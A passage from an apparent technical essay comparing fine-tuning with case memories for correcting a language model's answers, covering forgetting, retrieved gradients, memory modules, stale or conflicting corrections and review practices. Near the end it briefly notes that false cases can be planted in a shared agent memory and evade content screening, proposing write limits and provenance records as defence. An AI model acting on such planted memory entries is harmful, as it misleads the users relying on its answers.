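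In distillation, the teacher is a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions without seeing the fact. Forward divergence weights their disagreements by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse divergence weights them by the student's. Retention was better when the student wrote the answers, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' account, but training directly on varied examples did better still. On a second set of invented facts, training on repeated statements gave 2.9% and training on varied examples gave 36.8%.

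The training used for later facts mattered far more than the training used for the fact itself. In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught one fact, followed by ten others, and then tested the first:

| First fact taught by | Ten later facts taught by repeated statements (%) | Ten later facts taught by varied examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

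A maintainer can't protect a correction by training it in thoroughly, because its survival depends on how people make later corrections. Restricting the adapters' updates to keep them from interfering with one another, an approach similar to gradient projection, raised accuracy only slightly, from 44.4% to 46.7%, on questions that required applying or combining facts.

#### The same facts in the prompt

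Fine-tuning can be measured against letting the model read the fact when it answers. O'Neill and colleagues report that the original model, with the fact in its prompt, scored 91% under lenient scoring, which can't be compared with the strict 46%. They do give strict scores for questions that required applying or combining facts. After twenty rounds of training with varied examples, the model correctly answered 45.6% of these questions about the earlier facts from its weights. The same kind of retrained model answered 77.4% correctly when the researchers put the facts back into its prompt.

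They supplied the right fact directly, so a real memory would lose some of that advantage whenever its retriever failed. If the model always answered wrongly when the retriever missed the fact, the retriever would have to find it about 59% of the time for the two methods to score the same (0.774 × 0.59 ≈ 0.456).

The training also made the model worse at other tasks. Its score on 100 unrelated questions in mathematics, general knowledge and following a format fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. It also became worse at using facts given in its prompt. On facts it had never trained on, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. Fine-tuning a model that also uses a case memory may therefore make the memory less effective.

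Forgotten facts were still partly stored in the weights. In the repeated-statement runs, O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which the model could no longer answer any question about a fact it had been taught. Training had raised the log probability of the sentence stating that fact, and in the median case 69% of that increase remained. The wrong answers mostly contained material from a fact taught later. This resembles a retriever that keeps returning the newest case, but fine-tuning gives a maintainer no list of retrieved neighbours in which to notice the problem.

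These results support premise 5, but the experiment put weight training at a disadvantage in some ways. Most of the facts contradicted what the model knew, while many real corrections only fill a gap in its knowledge. The researchers trained on each new fact alone, without replaying earlier facts or the model's own text, which are the remedies with the best record. Repeated statements also changed the weights more than varied examples did, so the difference between their results may partly reflect the size of the change. Training on twenty facts with replay would have been a fairer test, though replay would also have required a store of past corrections.

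### What weights do better, and what each method costs

Retrieval adds computation to every question. Su, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrievable Gradients*, measured how long Llama models took to answer. The model with 8 billion weights took 28.3 milliseconds on its own and 34.6 with three retrieved passages of up to 200 tokens each. Twenty retrieved cases with long queries would add more time.

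They also estimated when processing documents in advance takes less compute than reading them for each question. Suppose there are N documents of d tokens each, the system retrieves three per question, and a backward pass, which computes gradients, takes as much compute as three forward passes. Processing every document once then takes about 3Nd units of compute, and reading three documents for each of Q questions takes 3Qd. These are equal when Q = N, so processing a collection of 100,000 documents in advance would save compute only after about 100,000 questions.

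The amount of computation is a poor argument against training for a single correction. Suppose a maintainer trains on 24 examples of 50 tokens each, and a forward and backward pass together take four times as much computation as a forward pass alone. Training then takes as much computation as reading 24 × 50 × 4 = 4,800 tokens. If twenty retrieved cases take up 2,000 tokens of every prompt, the system reads about that many tokens of cases in answering two or three questions. Training saves this computation only if the system stops retrieving altogether, though, because adding one more case to the memory leaves the prompt about the same length.

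Checking a fine-tuned model takes more work than training it. A maintainer who adds a case needs to recheck only the questions that retrieve it, but one who changes the weights has to rerun the whole test set and still won't know whether answers to questions outside it have changed. Malon and colleagues' 25 seconds don't include this checking. Fine-tuning also requires writing training examples. O'Neill and colleagues had a language model write 24 per fact, while the Worcester repair took one case.

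Weight training has a real advantage when many questions need the same skill, because then the gradients mostly agree and each example helps the others. Su and colleagues report average scores for the 8-billion-weight Llama on nine benchmarks in general knowledge, law and medicine:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 50.3 |
| Further training on the documents | 48.2 |
| Retrieved passages in the prompt | 51.3 |
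| Fine-tuned for the questions, no retrieval | 58.8 |
| Fine-tuned for the questions, with retrieval | 61.3 |

Fine-tuning for the kind of question gained 8.5 points without any lookup, while training on the documents' text lost 2.1. On a housing-law benchmark, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 46.0% to 80.2%, while retrieval alone reached 60.2%. If a query-writing model keeps joining conditions incorrectly across many kinds of questions, more training is probably the better fix. The case memory is better for correcting a missing relation name, which is closer to a single fact.

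Recalling a fact from the weights also doesn't depend on a search that may miss the right case. But the model may still fail to recall a fact it was trained on, as with the forgotten facts in O'Neill and colleagues' work.

### Retrieving a weight change for one question

Some recent systems try to combine the two approaches. Su and colleagues' system, ReGrad, stores gradients. For each document it computes the change in the weights that training on the document would make, and saves that change instead of applying it. When a question arrives, the system works as follows:

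1. A word-based search finds the three most relevant documents.
2. The program adds up their stored gradients and applies the sum to a small adapter in the model.
3. The model answers from the adjusted weights, without the documents in its prompt.
4. The program restores the original weights.

The adjustment for a question q has the same form as an ordinary training step:

θ_q = θ\* − α (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

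Nothing carries over to the next question, so interference can't build up. The three gradients can still interfere with one another, and irrelevant documents lowered accuracy about as much as they did with ordinary retrieval.

Plain gradients made the model worse than using no documents at all. They help it reproduce a document's text but not answer questions about it. Su and colleagues therefore trained the adapter's starting weights θ\* and the step sizes α on questions with known answers, so that one step on a document's text would improve the answers. This preparation doesn't transfer well. A 3-billion-weight model prepared on general questions dropped from 59.7 to 45.5 on medical ones, until the researchers also trained it on medical data.

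To test for accumulated damage, they added 10,000 documents in stages and compared ReGrad with continued training of the same adapter. The scores are average F1 on three sets of questions.

| Documents added | Continued training | ReGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 30.7 | 37.7 |
| 5,000 | 31.4 | 39.6 |
| 7,500 | 31.9 | 42.6 |
| 10,000 | 27.8 | 44.1 |

Results from continued training improved slightly and then fell, but only on two of the three sets. ReGrad kept improving, as one would expect, because more of the documents the questions needed had arrived and each question used only three documents.

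ReGrad averaged 64.4 on the nine benchmarks with the 8-billion-weight model, and 67.3 when the documents were also in the prompt. Fine-tuning with ordinary retrieval averaged 61.3. ReGrad took 30.8 milliseconds per question, less than ordinary retrieval, but it needs much more storage. Even for a 1-billion-weight model, each gradient takes a few hundred kilobytes, while the passage's text takes about one. A maintainer could delete a bad document and its gradient, as with a case, but could read only the document. ReGrad also still depends on finding the right document.

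### Training retrieved evidence into an added module

ResMem removes the search at answering time. Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, leave the language model's weights alone and train a separate module of 1.5 billion weights beside it. In training, one copy of the model reads a passage of Wikipedia together with related passages that a search has found. A second copy reads the passage without them. The module learns to adjust the second copy's predictions until they match the first's. It then replaces the search:

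z = z_base + γ s

Here z_base holds the model's scores for each possible next token, s holds the module's adjustments, and γ sets their strength. Setting γ to zero restores the original model exactly.

An earlier system, MLP Memory, trains its module to imitate a nearest-neighbour language model, without using the base model's predictions. The nearest-neighbour predictions are very confident, with at least 95% of the probability on one token at 87% of positions, compared with 24% for the model that reads evidence. A module that learns this confidence can easily override a correct answer from the base model.

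Han and colleagues counted fixed and broken answers separately, on 38,627 questions:

| System | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Net gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResMem | 704 | 381 | 0.84 |
| MLP Memory | 633 | 482 | 0.39 |

ResMem was better on both counts, but the gains are small. Going by the base model's scores, it fixed about 2.6% of the wrong answers and broke about 3.3% of the right ones. It improved overall accuracy only because the base model, Mistral-7B, got most of the questions wrong. At the same rates, ResMem would fix about three answers in 1,000 and break about 30 if the base model were already right 90% of the time.

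When Han and colleagues trained both kinds of module on the same evidence-reading teacher, the ResMem version broke fewer right answers but fixed fewer wrong ones, and the difference in overall score was too small to be conclusive. The extra repairs in the main comparison therefore came from the evidence-reading teacher.

The module avoids searching and longer prompts, but it needs about 2.9 gigabytes of memory and adds 8.6% to the answering time when the system handles 16 questions at once. Preparing it on a small part of Wikipedia required storing 32 gigabytes of data, compared with 602 for the nearest-neighbour method. Its drawback for fixing individual answers is that a maintainer can switch off the whole module but can't delete one bad correction.

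### Writing to a table inside the model

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, tested a design closer to a case memory. Some recent language models contain a large table of vectors, which they look up by short sequences of input tokens. Wu trained only the table rows that a new task used, and compared this with two forms of LoRA over seven successive tasks. The figures measure how much the model's internal representations of general text changed.

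| What the training changed | Change on mathematics (%) | Change on code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the table | 26 | 15 |
| A new adapter for each task, merged into the weights | 64 | 35 |
| One adapter for all tasks | 97 | 39 |

With the table, the change reached about its final size after the first task, while with the adapters it kept growing. An input that uses none of the rewritten rows gets exactly the same output as before, just as a question that doesn't retrieve a new case gets the same query. A maintainer can also see which rows changed and restore them.

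The table learned difficult tasks less well than the adapters did, and tasks that shared rows interfered with one another. It forgot as much of the earlier tasks as the single shared adapter did. This forgetting tracked changes in how the model represented the earlier tasks' inputs, and it occurred even though the model's general representations stayed stable. Wu still favors the table, arguing that the remaining problem is memory management: where to write, how much space to allow, and when to overwrite.

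## Keeping a growing memory of corrections sound

Premise 6 is that adding cases keeps working as corrections accumulate. The experiments so far are too small to show this. Mitchell and colleagues tested at most 75 corrections, and Cook and colleagues' agents practised on about 70 questions per database. Ripple-down rules have lasted for years in pathology laboratories, but they have explicit conditions, which cases lack.

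Four kinds of trouble can develop as a case memory grows:

| Trouble | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradictory cases: similar questions whose queries can't both be right | For "How many active users did we have yesterday?", one query counts everyone who logged in and another counts only people who sent a message |
| Outdated cases: right when added, until the database or the world changed | A stored query uses `educational_institution.colors`, and the database's owners later rename that relation |
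| Cases that were wrong when added | A maintainer stores the query about the North Dakota State Bison that found the right school only because a wrong relation made up for a wrong entity |
| Crowding: so many cases that the right one is harder to find or use | Colour cases for 30 schools fill all 20 places for the Marshall question, and none of them shows how to get from a person to a school |

### Choosing which cases to keep

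Researchers in case-based reasoning first studied crowding as a problem of speed. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, describe the utility problem, in which searching for stored knowledge costs more than the knowledge saves. A common remedy was to delete items that didn't pay for themselves, using a formula from Minton:

utility = (frequency of use × average saving) − cost of matching

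If an item helps with one problem in 100 and saves five seconds each time, but checking it takes 0.1 seconds on every problem, its utility is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 seconds per problem, so the system deletes it.

Smyth and Keane objected that the formula suits programs that can also solve problems from scratch, for which stored items only save time. A pure case-based system can't do that, so deleting the wrong case can leave it permanently unable to solve some problems. CBR-KBQA is in nearly the same position, since it could almost never use a relation that no case contained. People may ask about school colours only once a year, which would give the Worcester case a low utility. But if no other case has the colour relation, deleting the Worcester case brings the error back.

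Smyth and Keane therefore judged cases by what the system would lose without them:

Coverage(c) = the set of problems that case c can solve

Reachable(p) = the set of cases that can solve problem p

Footprint deletion is a policy for choosing which cases to remove. It uses the problems in the stored cases as a sample of future problems, since nobody can list them all. A case is pivotal if no other case can solve its problem. It is auxiliary if another case can solve every problem it can solve and more. Support cases form groups in which each case can solve the same problems, so the system needs only one from each group. The policy removes auxiliary cases first, then cases from the largest support groups, and pivotal cases last.

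A test of footprint deletion used a system that valued houses. The system started with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems, and could hold at most 75 as it learned. At the end, it could still solve every problem with footprint deletion, compared with 86% with random deletion and 80% with deletion by Minton's formula. Of the original 50 cases, 20 were pivotal and 25 belonged to seven support groups, so the 20 pivotal cases and one from each group, 27 in total, would have been enough.

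This policy depends on future problems resembling the stored ones. Leake and Wilson (2000), in *Remembering Why to Remember*, argue that a compact memory with good coverage doesn't always perform well when some problems are much more common than others. *Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* found that Smyth and Keane's algorithm is sensitive to noisy cases. A likely reason is that a wrong case agrees with none of its neighbours, so it looks pivotal and the policy protects it from deletion. *Remembering to Add* selects which cases to add instead of which to delete.

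Storage is now plentiful, but the model's input has room for only 20 cases. Adding new cases can therefore undo an earlier repair by pushing out the case it depends on. Suppose the Worcester case is the 15th nearest neighbour of the Marshall question. If maintainers add six closer cases, it drops to 21st, and the model no longer receives it. Maintainers can catch this by recording which case repaired each question and checking after every addition that the retriever still returns it. This check doesn't require running the language model.

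### Old and new versions side by side

Even when the retriever finds the right correction, the model can answer incorrectly if it also sees an outdated version. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this with numbered statements, where a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one about the same fact. For example, one statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later, invented one names Thomas Kyd. The model read four statements for each of 74 questions. In one condition, these were the current statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. The prompt explained the numbering in both conditions.

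| Model | Accuracy without the outdated statement (%) | Accuracy with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 87.8 |

All 50 answers that became wrong gave the outdated value. The test probably exaggerates the problem for a company's private data, because many of the outdated values were true in the real world and the models had already learned them. The larger model also did much better. Still, both models were given the correction and a rule for recognising it.

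In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) tested what happens as updates accumulate. Llama-3.1-8B received a 6,000-token text containing one outdated fact, along with 1 to 512 one-sentence updates. Only one update corrected that fact, and the others revised different facts of the same kind. Each question required combining two facts. Shepard kept only questions that the model answered correctly from a corrected text and wrongly from the outdated one, so the figures are the percentages of these failures that the update repaired.

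| What the model received with the outdated text | 1 update (%) | 512 updates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All updates | 34.1 | 9.0 |
| All updates, ordered by relevance to the question | 34.1 | 19.6 |
| Only the newest update for each fact | 34.1 | 22.0 |
| Only the updates that a retriever ranked highest | 34.1 | 23.5 |

The retriever ranked the right update first at every size, so retrieval failure doesn't explain the drop in the last row. Accuracy fell much less when Shepard replaced the other updates with the same amount of prose that revised nothing, so the drop came mostly from the other revisions rather than the length of the input. But more accuracy was lost before any other updates were added, since a single correct update failed about two thirds of the time.

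More updates sometimes helped. On questions that needed only one fact, the repair rate rose by 16.7 points between 1 and 32 updates and then levelled off. Shepard didn't establish whether the content of the extra updates or just the extra text caused the rise.

The wording of an update mattered more than the number of updates. With a single update, the model used the correction 92.9% of the time if the sentence included the question it answered, 44.4% if it only stated the new fact, and 10.6% if it gave a labelled value without naming the question. This is encouraging for case memories because every case includes a question, but Shepard's updates named the exact question being asked, and a retrieved case usually has only a similar one. Including the question also made the model adopt a false value 87.7% of the time.

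Both experiments left the outdated text in place. In a case memory, a maintainer can remove the conflict altogether by deleting or editing the old case, but the hard part is finding it. *Maintaining Case-Based Reasoners* (Wilson and Leake, 2001) describes a version of the CARET system that looks for contradictions by retrieving a group of similar cases, choosing the best one, and flagging any whose solution differs sharply from that case's solution.

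A comparable check for queries would flag pairs of cases that have similar questions but no relation in common. It would also raise false alarms. With the invented vectors used earlier, the Worcester colour case and the Duke mascot case have a similarity of 56/65 ≈ 0.86 and share no relation, but both are correct. So someone who knows the database has to judge each flagged pair.

### Finding cases that have gone out of date

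Cases that hold queries have an advantage over notes that state facts in ordinary language, because a program can test them by running every stored query again after the database changes. If someone has renamed a relation, the queries that use it will return an error or nothing.

This won't catch a query that still runs but no longer means what it did. A table may have stopped receiving new data, or a company may have changed its definition of an active user. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice changes that nobody states outright. In one of its 400 scenarios, a user says they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg, so the assistant should stop assuming they cycle. The best model gave acceptable responses to 55.2% of the questions.

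Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In another scenario, a user who lives in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot, and the assistant is supposed to infer that they have moved. Models have improved at simpler updates. *Supersede* (2026) cites OpenAI's own figure of 75.1% for updating outdated context, up from 9.4% in 2024, but that is still too low for a maintainer to leave updates to the model.

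If a change affects many cases and correcting each one takes an expert, the maintainer can postpone the work. In Wilson and Leake's example, a new shopping centre changes nearby house prices, which makes the prices in old valuation cases wrong. The system can revise each case the next time it retrieves it. Wilson and Leake call this lazy updating, and it saves effort when people use only a small part of the memory. For queries, the maintainer would mark every case that uses the changed table, and the system would hold back each marked case until someone had checked it.

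### How mistakes spread

A wrong case can do more damage than an outdated one because it can cause errors as soon as it is stored. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, using three agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini and used their own past attempts as examples. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

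| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that agreed with the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The health-records agent most resembles CBR-KBQA. When it stored every attempt, it ended with about 2,400 records and did worse than with its original 100. When it stored only correct attempts, it ended with about 1,000 records and more than doubled its accuracy. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to experience following, their term for an agent's tendency to produce output more like the stored output when the new task is more like the retrieved one. A point fix relies on the same tendency.

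The last row represents a careful human reviewer, whom Xiong and colleagues simulated by comparing each attempt with the known answer. Real reviewers will miss some errors. A language model was a cheaper reviewer and helped a great deal with health records, but the driving agent did worse with it than with no additions.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that the agent had retrieved more than a set number of times and that had led to bad answers on average. When answers were judged against the known correct ones, this removed about 230 of the health-records agent's 1,012 records and raised its accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. When a language model judged the answers instead, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. A history of failures is useful evidence against a case only if the failed answers can be identified reliably.

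Deleting an incorrect case may not remove its effects. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that write general rules from records of their past attempts. If an agent acts on a wrong rule, the record of that attempt can lead it to write a new rule with the same error, and the new rule remains after the original is deleted. They found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, which is weaker evidence than tracing an error from one rule to the next.

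They propose keeping only the records. For each task, their agent writes new guidance from the records if it predicts that this will help, and discards the guidance afterwards. They compared this method with storing records, rules, or both, using three models on three benchmarks. Their method had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated science tasks, it scored 52.6%, compared with 43.8% for records alone, 34.0% for rules alone and 36.3% for both.

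Errors could spread through a case memory if maintainers let the system draft the queries for new cases. The system drafts them by copying from existing cases, so one case that wrongly uses the mascot relation for colours could lead to several more with the same mistake.

### Keeping the grounds of a correction

In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) examined what a memory must contain for someone to correct it later. In one example, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, which comes to $46. A planted note gives the pens subtotal as $27, so the model arrives at $55. In a new session, the model receives only a short memory of the first session and a message that the pens subtotal is wrong. The model can redo the sum if the memory contains the prices and quantities, but not if it contains only the $55 total.

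| What the memory kept | Right total, Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Right total, Grok 4.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong total | 0 | 0 |
| The wrong total and unrelated filler text | 0 | 0 |
| The prices and quantities | 99 | 100 |

Both models always declined to answer when the memory was empty. When it held only the wrong total, Llama confidently gave a wrong answer 17% of the time and Grok 57%. The empty memory was no easier to correct, because neither memory had the numbers needed to redo the sum, but it did less harm.

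The effect depended on the model and on the form of the answer. Four of the eight models that Kwon tested gave more wrong answers with the lossy memory, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models declined to answer either way. But when Kwon required a number in the answer field, GPT-5.4 returned the inherited wrong total 72% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 85% of the time. Neither ever gave that number with an empty memory. Requiring a question-answering model to always output a query likewise prevents it from declining, so the system should give it a way to do so.

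Kwon used small problems and planted errors, and the effect was milder when the models made their own errors. The remedy also worked less well when Kwon asked a language model to compress a conversation and keep the source of each conclusion. Later corrections then succeeded 49–88% of the time, depending on the task and the model that answered. Having a stronger model write the memory raised this to 100% on the arithmetic problems.

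A stored query meets Kwon's condition better than a stored answer does, since the database recalculates the result each time. But a query contains decisions that its text doesn't explain. If a case about active users leaves out external accounts, a later maintainer who doubts this choice can see the filter but not the reason for it. It helps to store the failed question and the reason for the correction with the query, or at least a link to the document or person behind the correction.

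### A deployed example at OpenAI

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a system that faces most of these problems. Employees ask the agent questions in ordinary language, and it finds tables, then writes and runs SQL. More than 3,500 people use the company's data platform, which holds 70,000 datasets, many of them easy to confuse.

When a user corrects the agent, it offers to save the correction as a memory. Users can also write and edit memories themselves, and each memory is either personal or global. Memories are meant for corrections that are hard to work out from the agent's other sources, such as the exact string that identifies a particular experiment in the data. The agent also draws on table descriptions, past queries, the code that produces the tables, company documents and live queries, so a missing memory doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong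 answer.

To catch regressions, the team keeps a set of important questions, each with a handwritten reference SQL query. The agent writes its own query for each question, the program runs both queries, and a model grades the result, ignoring differences that don't matter. These tests run continuously during development.

Xu and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the memory. They give one example, a question about daily users of ChatGPT's image generator, which the agent finished in 1 minute 22 seconds with memory but was still working on after 22 minutes without it. One example can't show how often saved corrections help or cause errors.

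In *AI Agents to Make Sense of Data at OpenAI*, a talk published in June 2026, Xu mentions an intermediate scope for a team's channel, which lets a team keep its own definition without imposing it on everyone. Memories can still conflict within one scope, so Xu's team relies on an offline job to prune them and on the model to disregard any that don't fit the question.

A listener assumed that the regression tests run without memories and asked how the team would notice a memory that made answers worse. Xu seemed to accept the assumption and said that bad memories do occur. The team finds them by inspecting the agent's reasoning, then prunes the memory, and was looking into tests that include memories. Tests without memories can detect when a new model or prompt has made the agent worse, but they can't detect when a newly added correction has done so.

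### Adding, checking and removing cases

Personal corrections can take effect at once, because a mistake in one affects only the person who made it, but a shared correction needs a reviewer. In HOMER, a help-desk system from the 1990s that Wilson and Leake describe, the operators who answered users' questions entered new cases, and an administrator checked them for redundancy and inconsistency before they went into the central memory. For a case that holds a query, the reviewer should also run the query and look at some questions that would now retrieve the case.

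People may also insert false cases on purpose. Reading the text of a case is a weak defence because a false case can look like any other. Shepard cites attacks on agents' memories that content screening failed to catch. It is safer to limit who can write to the shared memory and to record who wrote each case.

That record should also include the date, the question that prompted the correction, and any earlier cases the system used to draft the query. If a contributor turns out to have misunderstood a table, a maintainer can then find all of that person's cases and any the system later drafted from them.

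Removing a case needs as much care as adding one. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest marking replaced facts as inactive while keeping the record of where they came from. In a case memory, the retriever should not be able to return an inactive case, since a label in the prompt may not stop the model from using it. Before removing a case, the maintainer should check whether it is the only one with a particular relation and rerun the questions that retrieve it.

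Compton and Jansen re-checked every cornerstone case after each change to their rules. In a case memory, a maintainer needs to rerun only the test questions that retrieve the new case. If each of N cases comes with one test question, and each question retrieves k cases, the tests make kN retrievals, an average of k per case. With k = 20, a typical addition means rerunning about 20 questions, whether the memory holds 500 cases or 50,000. Someone still has to judge the answers that changed, but premise 6 requires only that the work of checking one addition not grow with the memory, and it doesn't have to. The right answers will change with the database, so it is better to store each question with a reference query, as OpenAI's team does, than with a fixed answer.
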